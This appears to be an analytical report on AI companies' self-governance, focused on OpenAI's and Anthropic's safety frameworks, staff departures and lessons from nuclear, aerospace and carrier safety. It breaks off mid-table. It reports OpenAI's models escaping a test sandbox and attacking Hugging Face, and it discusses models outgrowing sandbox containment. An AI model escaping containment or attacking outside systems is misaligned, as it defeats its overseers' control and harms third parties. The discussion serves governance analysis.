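# Internal coordination and the credibility of AI companies' self-governance

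## What self-governance means in an AI company, and what would make it credible

A few companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Self-governance means that a company sets, applies and enforces its own safety rules without an outside body that can compel it to do so.

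The law has begun to regulate this arrangement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates them, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit their safety rules to the EU's AI Office. The code sets criteria for those rules, but companies still write the rules themselves, as they do in California.

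A company's written rules do little unless its staff act on them together. This requires internal coordination, in which teams pass information, decisions and responsibility to one another so that they act on the same facts and rules. Much of the dispute over self-governance is about how bad this coordination is and whether a company can fix it itself.

### Who decides on safety

Several kinds of staff contribute to a safety decision. Researchers train the models and measure what they can do. Security engineers protect the model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model) and build sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments for risky tests. Product teams choose features and release dates. Policy teams write the rules for users and deal with governments, and lawyers work out what the statutes require. A researcher may know that a model has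 become good at breaking into computers without knowing that the product team has promised it to customers for next month.

OpenAI has published more detail than most companies on how it divides this work. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor how models behave in products, act against people who break the rules, and pass what they learn back to the teams that work on the models. In the 2023 version of its safety rules, OpenAI assigned coordination to a Preparedness team, which it expected to collect proposals from the security, policy research and other safety teams and report to a central advisory group.

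Accounts conflict on who does that job now. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the team still existed and that the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether a team still coordinates work across those risks or only a manager does.

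The second version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out who makes decisions above the level of the teams. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, which here means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, may approve or reject the recommendation and makes every final decision, including the decision to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

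OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". This rule stops a divided group from blocking an urgent decision, but it also means that the group's advice is not binding, so the board is the only body in the chain that can overrule the chief executive.

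Under the 2025 rules, the advisory group reviews every release within their scope. OpenAI's later description is looser. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described a safety review before a model moves to each next stage and wrote that staff may take the resulting determinations to the advisory group. The two documents may describe different reviews, but an outsider cannot easily tell.

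### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires the company to add security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds.

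A company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of difficult hacking tasks that a model completes, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the share of malicious requests that its filters stop. If the danger passes a set level, the protection must reach a set level too. Stelling and colleagues add that a company that cannot provide the required protection should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. The company sets these rules beforehand so that nobody has to invent a standard in the week of a launch, when the pressure to find the model safe is greatest.

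OpenAI applies the framework to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of a model to speed up AI research). The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans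 to sell the model.

The path from test to decision runs roughly as follows.

1. Staff write a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the advisory group approves it.
2. Before a release, staff run automated tests, having chosen in advance the scores that count as a warning. They test a version of the model that seldom refuses requests and equip it with the best available tools, since a serious attacker would try to get the same performance.
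3. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive" such as expert attack testing or a laboratory study.
4. For a model over the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk left over.
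5. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes changes.
6. Leadership decides, under the eye of the board committee.

Nearly every step requires judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capabilities. The advisory group weighs the scores alongside everything else it knows.

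In August 2026, a test result changed what people at OpenAI were allowed to do under this procedure, before the company had made a formal finding. A forthcoming model, Astra, had evaluation results strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, though it had not classified the model as Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release.

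The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Whether the partial pause in this case complied depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level, and on whether OpenAI had written the missing standard by then. Later that month OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it was selling GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

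OpenAI has also begun to argue that release is too late for the main check. In September 2026, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries.

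The companies keep separate documents for legal compliance alongside these voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California and the EU, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. The legal documents do not exactly match the voluntary ones. OpenAI's legal document sets its threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far lower than the "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. The legal department runs the process for updating the legal document, while the advisory group and the head of the safety organisation are responsible for the voluntary one, so the company also has to coordinate between them.

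### Ability, willingness and verification

A company is credible when outsiders have reason to believe it will keep a promise. Its credibility depends on three things, and each can be used as a test.

Ability means that the company can do what it promises. Even a sincere promise to contain a model during testing is worth little if the model can escape the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ability also depends on organisation. A company with excellent safeguards cannot keep its promise if word of a problem doesn't reach the person who controls those safeguards.

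Willingness means that the company will keep its promise even when doing so takes money or time. Promises that require no sacrifice are almost no evidence of willingness, so the useful evidence comes from occasions when the company gave something up for safety. For example, OpenAI introduced extra monitoring in the summer of 2026, which adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A framework can also state in advance when the company may relax its promise. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival.

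Verification means that outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause in development, and that readers often cannot tell who holds the final decision or a veto. If a promise is vague enough, nobody can show that the company broke it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact them, and it decides when a release warrants outside testing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, asked the public not to take his arrival as an endorsement. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

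A company can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Corvid, an imaginary company, promises to switch off its model within an hour if the model starts helping people to build weapons. Its engineers have built the switch and rehearse with it every month, so Corvid passes the test of ability. Then an alarm comes in during the week of a large share sale. Only the chief executive may order a shutdown, and she asks for another week of analysis instead. Corvid fails the test of willingness because it could have kept its promise and did not. If the alarm went only to an internal log, Corvid also fails the test of verification, because its customers don't know about the alarm and continue to trust the switch.

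### Coordination failure and conflict of interest

In another version of the story, the alarm reaches Corvid's monitoring team on a Friday night, the team sends it to an address that nobody reads at weekends, and the chief executive doesn't hear of it until Monday. Everybody at Corvid wanted the model off. This is a coordination failure, in which people want the same thing but act on different facts. The earlier version was a conflict of interest, because the chief executive had the facts but did not want what the safety staff wanted.

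Coordination failures and conflicts of interest need different remedies. To fix a coordination failure, a company needs a shared record of test results, a named owner for each risk, a rule on who must alert whom, and drills to check that these work. It has its own reasons to make these changes, since nobody inside gains from poor coordination. But they don't resolve a conflict of interest, because a chief executive who wants to ship will still overrule her safety staff, only with fuller information. That problem requires changing who decides or the consequences they face, through an independent veto, a board that will use its powers, a court or a regulator. These remedies work badly on pure coordination failures. A fine, for example, gives a company a motive to find out why a warning didn't reach the right person, but doesn't teach it how to fix the problem.

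Most of OpenAI's internal procedures address coordination. The advisory group gathers evidence from many teams, a fast-track procedure speeds up urgent cases, and employees may ask for a summary of test results and recommendations, within limits for very sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, and Anthropic has an anonymous channel for such reports. These channels help with both coordination and conflicts of interest, but only if staff dare to use them and somebody with power listens. The advisory group offers little protection against a conflict of interest at the top, since the people it might need to contradict choose its members, so that protection has to come from the board.

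Real cases are seldom as clear as Corvid's. An executive who would rather not know about a problem can leave the reporting system understaffed, and the result will look like honest confusion. From outside, a lost warning and an ignored one may look identical, because the model stayed on in both cases. Telling them apart takes access to people and records within the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, make this point from experience in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote to the advisory group and the board committee that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need close contact with outside experts to deal with them. They have a personal stake in the dispute, but their argument does not depend on who was right about the dismissals.

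### Three positions

Some critics argue that a company cannot keep its safety promises, even if its leaders are sincere, when its teams fail to share warnings or follow common rules. They conclude that such a company should not have the final say over advanced AI.

Defenders of self-governance reply that the companies have the knowledge, access and speed the task demands, and that every large organisation makes mistakes. In their view, a company that finds, discloses and fixes its faults is showing that self-governance works.

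Sceptics of regulation doubt that moving the decision outside the company would help, because officials face political pressure, depend on the industry for expertise and may come to serve it (regulatory capture). They argue that anyone who distrusts companies because of their incentives should question regulators' incentives too.

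## The case that companies with divided teams cannot govern advanced AI

The critics can make their case without accusing anyone at an AI company of greed or dishonesty. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To control an advanced AI system, many teams have to act together, quickly and without serious mistakes.
2. AI companies often fail to do this on easier problems.
3. The task gets harder as models improve.
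4. So the companies cannot reliably keep their safety promises, even the ones they sincerely mean.

The conclusion is that companies with divided teams are unable to govern advanced AI, so evidence that their leaders mean well does not rebut it. The argument alone does not show that someone else should have the final say.

### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson made a version of this argument in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 frontier launches.

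Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards in response. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he thought failures were inevitable under this approach and that the stakes rise as the technology improves. In an NPR interview (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), he said the approach had worked well for chatbots, but argued that agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than OpenAI's systems had needed even a few months earlier.

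Robinson meant the kind of redundancy a commercial airport has, where a tired mechanic may tick the wrong box but another safeguard keeps the mistake from causing a crash. In extracts reprinted by the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. This is one person's recollection rather than a survey of the staff, but he oversaw the safety reports for a dozen launches and would probably have met such people if they had played much part in those launches.

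He wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but he blamed a culture of overconfidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the moment needs a humility "that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to change the culture from inside, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

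OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports that he also listed changes: tighter security where OpenAI researches and tests models, training that rewards doing a task responsibly as well as finishing it, more work with outside evaluators, and better real-time monitoring.

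The pauses are mainly evidence of willingness, which Robinson had not denied, but the other changes do bear on ability. A critic could say that OpenAI is again repairing its safeguards after they have failed, the habit Robinson complained about. None of the changes is the one he asked for first, bringing in safety expertise from other fields. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 would not prevent serious incidents now.

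Robinson is a weak authority on how a model works inside. He is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, and his team's job was to explain to the public what the technical teams had built. But because he depended on other teams for his information, he was in a good position to see how well they worked together.

### Evidence of disorder on easier problems

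Some of the evidence for the second premise comes from ordinary engineering. In 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, published an account of his time there. The workforce had grown from about 1,000 to 3,000 in a year, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, and staff coordinated almost entirely through Slack. People could start projects on their own initiative, so teams did overlapping work and wrote several code libraries for the same job.

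The safety teams have also been disrupted. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and distributed the work across the company. Rosie Campbell left later that year, after OpenAI had dissolved its AGI Readiness team. She had joined in 2021 to set up safety policies for the API that developers use to access OpenAI's models, and had then moved to policy research. In her farewell message she told colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue her kind of work inside the company, and that she was unsettled by the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture. Her experience shows that after a reorganisation, nobody may be responsible for work that a team used to do.

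OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team early in 2026. In July it put the safety teams under its research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened, and as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

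This is probably the critics' best piece of evidence, because it comes from a senior executive who had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Chen, however, offered it as a reason to give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, safety researchers who sit beside the developers can catch a problem before the important design decisions are final, but a separate team finds it easier to push back when the safe choice conflicts with a launch. So the merger may well reduce coordination failures while making conflicts of interest worse.

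The motives for the later changes are harder to determine. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says that OpenAI described that summer's staff cuts as "streamlining" before its planned share listing, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to drop "side quests". A departure also doesn't prove that anything was wrong, since people leave companies for many reasons.

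### Why the task gets harder

Robinson gave an example of the third premise. Engineers test a dangerous model inside a sandbox, but they are also training models that are good at breaking out of sandboxes. At some point the model may be better at getting out than the engineers are at keeping it in. After that, safety depends on whether the model behaves well when nobody can check, and he thinks no one yet knows how to ensure that it will.

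In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare controlling superhuman AI to three hard engineering problems. These are space probes, which nobody can repair by hand after launch; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for the one flaw the defenders missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI combines all three difficulties and that the companies' knowledge of it is closer to alchemy than to engineering. In their view, developers can practise on weak models, but their methods then have to work the first time on a model strong enough to defeat them.

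For Yudkowsky and Soares, internal disorder is almost a side issue. Even a perfectly coordinated company would fail, because its methods wouldn't work. They therefore support the claim that the task gets harder, but give no reason to think that better teamwork or management would solve it.

People in the industry disagree about whether trial and error has run its course. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment a massive success, and argued that if it is now too dangerous to scale much further, the companies will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who helped popularise the term, agreed that some things can only be learned in the real world, but regretted that the phrase had given people licence to be sloppy. A company learns little by releasing a product with flaws it already knows about, and gains only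 an earlier release.

This seems right, and it narrows the criticism. Trial and error is a good way to learn when the errors are small and the lessons are new, so Robinson's argument applies where an error could be very large or where the company already knew what would go wrong.

### What earlier disasters suggest

Sociologists studied how organisations fail with dangerous technology long before AI companies existed. Charles Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators believed the valve was shut because its indicator light had gone out, but the light went out whenever the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it did. They worried that there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more.

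In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts of the system affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

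These properties require opposite kinds of management. A complex system needs people on site who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs central control and rehearsed responses. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

A company that runs large numbers of AI agents has high interactive complexity, since the agents can affect one another and outside systems in ways nobody designed. It is less clear whether the company is also tightly coupled. An agent can act within seconds, but the company can stop a training run or postpone a launch, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra. A reactor crew with a melting core has no such option. AI development therefore has slack if the company chooses to use it, but Chen's shorter release cycles use up that slack.

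The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold and let hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it look more like an expected part of flying, until people accepted evidence that would have alarmed them at the beginning. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

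Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. A specialist sees the raw data, a manager sees a summary, and the manager's manager sees a line stating that the risk is acceptable. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and she rejected the popular story that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Her account is therefore useful to critics who grant that AI companies are sincere. OpenAI's process has some of the same risk, because staff condense test results into a report for a committee that advises the chief executive.

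In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined records of close calls to ask whether American nuclear weapons had avoided accidental detonation through good organisation or partly through luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors to their planes. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

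The alarm, a safety device, created the danger that night. Sagan found more broadly that organisations learn badly from near misses because the people who write the reports have reasons to protect their reputations. A clean record may show that a system is safe, or only that it has been lucky so far.

### A warning that must pass five teams

A company can be unreliable even when its people are competent. Suppose a tester at Corvid, the imaginary company, finds something alarming, and the warning has to pass through five teams to reach the person who can stop the model. If each team passes on 90% of the warnings it gets, the chance that this one arrives is 0.9^5, or about 59%. For 95% of warnings to arrive, each team would have to pass on about 99% of them.

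Corvid could add a second route through another five teams. If the two routes fail independently, both fail 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), so 83% of warnings get through.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Staff on both routes may have the same training, read the same dashboards and hold the same view of what counts as dangerous. Suppose that, as a result, staff on neither route would recognise 30% of warnings. If each route still delivers 59% of all warnings, it must deliver about 84% of the recognisable ones. Together the routes then deliver 98% of the recognisable warnings, which is only 68% of the total.

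| Arrangement | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| One route through five teams | 59% |
| Two independent routes of five teams | 83% |
| Two routes with a shared blind spot | 68% |
| One route through two teams | 81% |

The last row shows the easiest improvement. Cutting three teams out of the chain helps almost as much as building a complete second route. This gives Robinson's complaint about hiring a practical meaning, since someone from aviation is less likely to share the blind spots of people who have only worked in software.

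The numbers are invented, and real warnings don't follow such a simple pattern. A worried tester will send the message again or walk over to someone's desk, but a busy team is likely to drop several warnings in the same week.

### Organisations that mostly get it right

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, which included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations that ought to have had frequent disasters but did not, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their examples were air traffic control, a nuclear power plant, and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within a few metres of fuel and weapons.

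In a 1987 paper with Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck has the authority and duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Several people watch or listen to the same operation, so one person's mistake seldom goes unnoticed. The crews managed this although they were young and constantly changing, which is evidence against the view that staff turnover alone makes an AI company unsafe.

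La Porte also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control. In a 1991 paper with Paula Consolini, he described organisations that switch between ways of working. In quiet periods they follow the hierarchy and the manual. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In emergencies they use responses that everyone has rehearsed.

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe argued that reliable organisations are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations and defer to expertise over rank. In one story from this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation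 at a formal ceremony.

AI companies could copy much of this fairly soon. They could let any tester halt a run, reward people who report their own mistakes, rehearse emergencies and hire people who have done such work elsewhere. Other advantages are harder to acquire. The carrier crews and reactor operators worked with technology that engineers understood well, and they repeated the same operations for years. Robinson calls alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, a science problem, not an engineering one. Drills cannot make up for not knowing the safe procedure. The reliable organisations also had employers or customers who would pay for slower work, and outside bodies that watched them closely. A company that competes on release dates has to find the extra time and money itself.

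The research only partly supports the critics. It shows that large, complicated organisations can become very reliable, so disorder need not be permanent. But these organisations did not become reliable by shipping first and fixing problems later, and few managed it without supervision.

### Does ordinary disorder predict failures of safety?

The argument is weakest here because companies can be careless about some things and careful about others, and often they should be. Duplicate code libraries waste money, but a fast-growing company may sensibly tolerate that. French-Owen, who described the duplication, also wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders tend to assume.

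Duplicated code predicts failures in safety work only if the two have a common cause. In his memo, Chen traced the coordination problems in safety work to faster training and shorter release cycles, which would plausibly also lead engineers to write the same library twice. If the cause is instead growth in headcount, the problems could be temporary. Critics have a stronger case if they leave out the code libraries and rely on failures in safety work itself, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

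The case also relies heavily on one company, OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, thinks that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that this shows among its technical staff. He adds that many people there seem confident that they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals, which is the attitude Robinson warned about. This is one outsider's impression from conversations, but it suggests that companies differ and that conclusions about OpenAI should not automatically be applied to the others.

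Testimony from insiders also has a selection problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff were over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Interviews like these can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

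*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, November 2026) summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some staff at both companies feared that the models in use internally were too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning to be concerned about the danger. Some researchers wanted all new training to stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control the models.

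Teams can disagree strongly about what to do and still share the same facts and follow the same rules, so disagreement alone should not be counted as disorder. Given how uncertain the science is, an organisation in which nobody objected would be more worrying. High-reliability organisations seek out objections. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition to slow frontier development, according to Korbak and colleagues, and they probably would not have signed if they had expected to lose their jobs for it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because companies fear that staff who come to see them as the villains will leave.

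But an objection has to be able to change the decision. On a call the night before Challenger flew, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged their data, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. The senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision were not on the call, and nobody told them about the engineers' objections. Robinson's case is less dramatic, but he concluded that he could do more outside the company than inside it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly until then, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are right that staff are afraid, OpenAI may look more united while becoming less safe.

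## The case for self-governance, and the record of promises kept and dropped

Defenders of self-governance only have to show that an AI company, faults included, would govern its own models better than anyone likely to take over the job. Their best arguments concern what a company knows, how fast it can change its rules, what it loses when it fails, and how it can use public promises to get its own departments to cooperate.

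### Knowledge, speed and reputation

A developer has its model months before anyone else, can test it with the refusals switched off, and knows its own defences. Anthropic (2026) built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with the company's bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to find ways past the same filters. The comparison, which Anthropic designed and marked itself, covered 8 questions and 3 generations of filter, making 24 contests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other, and it took a day or two where the bounties had taken weeks or months. An outside inspector would have needed unusually deep access to do this.

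Companies can also rewrite a rule in weeks. Anthropic (2026) counts eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from February 2026 onwards. One revision that April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to request outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that governments move far too slowly by comparison.

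But a company can relax a rule as quickly as it can improve one. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said it did this because rushed tests are worse, which may well be true. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers covered by its next security standard and brought that standard into force the same month. Both changes may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company had to agree to them.

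The argument from reputation starts with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". Some evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and others followed, though governments had also asked for them at the Seoul summit in 2024.

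A damaged reputation can also hurt a company. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model. He called the decision proactive, and outsiders can't tell how much the criticism influenced it. In any case, reputational pressure only restrains conduct that recruits, customers and journalists can see.

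### Public promises as an internal tool

Public promises can also help a company coordinate internally. Suppose the head of security at Corvid, the imaginary company, wants every team to move its experiments onto isolated machines. The research director agrees to move after the next training run, and the product director after the next launch. Neither reports to the head of security, both have a decent excuse, and the move never happens. Then Corvid publishes a deadline. A delay will embarrass the whole company, the chief executive will ask who caused it, and each director knows that the others face the same question. The head of security can point to the date instead of asking for favours.

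In February 2026, Anthropic first published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic explains there that many of the goals require people in different departments to work together "across reporting lines", and that it hopes publication will act as a "forcing function". All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so they can compare the goals with what they see at work. The goals don't bind the company. In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described them as public targets that it would grade openly.

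Anthropic also publishes a log of changes to the roadmap, which had 12 entries by October 19, 2026. Sorted by goal, they come to this:

| Goal | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Met by April |
| Report on how data retention could improve safeguards | Met in March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met by July |
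| Beat the bug bounty with an internal attack system | Met in October, before the January 2027 deadline |
| Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects | Moved from May 15 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | Retired, partly done |
| Harden security across the company | Open, due July 2027 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | Open, due January 2027 |
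| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Open, due January 2027 |
| Publish two further policy proposals | Added in October, due December 2026 and January 2027 |

Anthropic met four goals, more or less met one after a delay, and retired one. This is a respectable record for eight months, and Anthropic was candid in parts of the log. It wrote that it had postponed the moonshot work to free people for the company-wide security goal, and that the resulting prototype largely left out physical security. If there had been no public date, Anthropic would probably have postponed the work without telling anyone.

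But the four completed goals look like work that one or two teams can finish: a report, a policy paper, a testing system and the start of a project. The two goals that most need departments to cooperate, company-wide hardening and the monitoring of all AI development, are still open. So the log doesn't yet show whether the forcing function works where Anthropic most needs it.

The retired goal concerned the Constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic had planned to challenge its own arguments that its models are well aligned, but did less of this than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These explanations are reasonable, but retiring the goal leaves the roadmap without a major alignment goal until Anthropic writes a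 new one.

A public deadline helps fix coordination failures but does less about executives' conflicts of interest, because the executives who would be embarrassed by missing a goal can also rewrite it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

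### Why each company keeps going

Even a well-coordinated company may not want to keep a promise that lets a rival get ahead, as a small game shows. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
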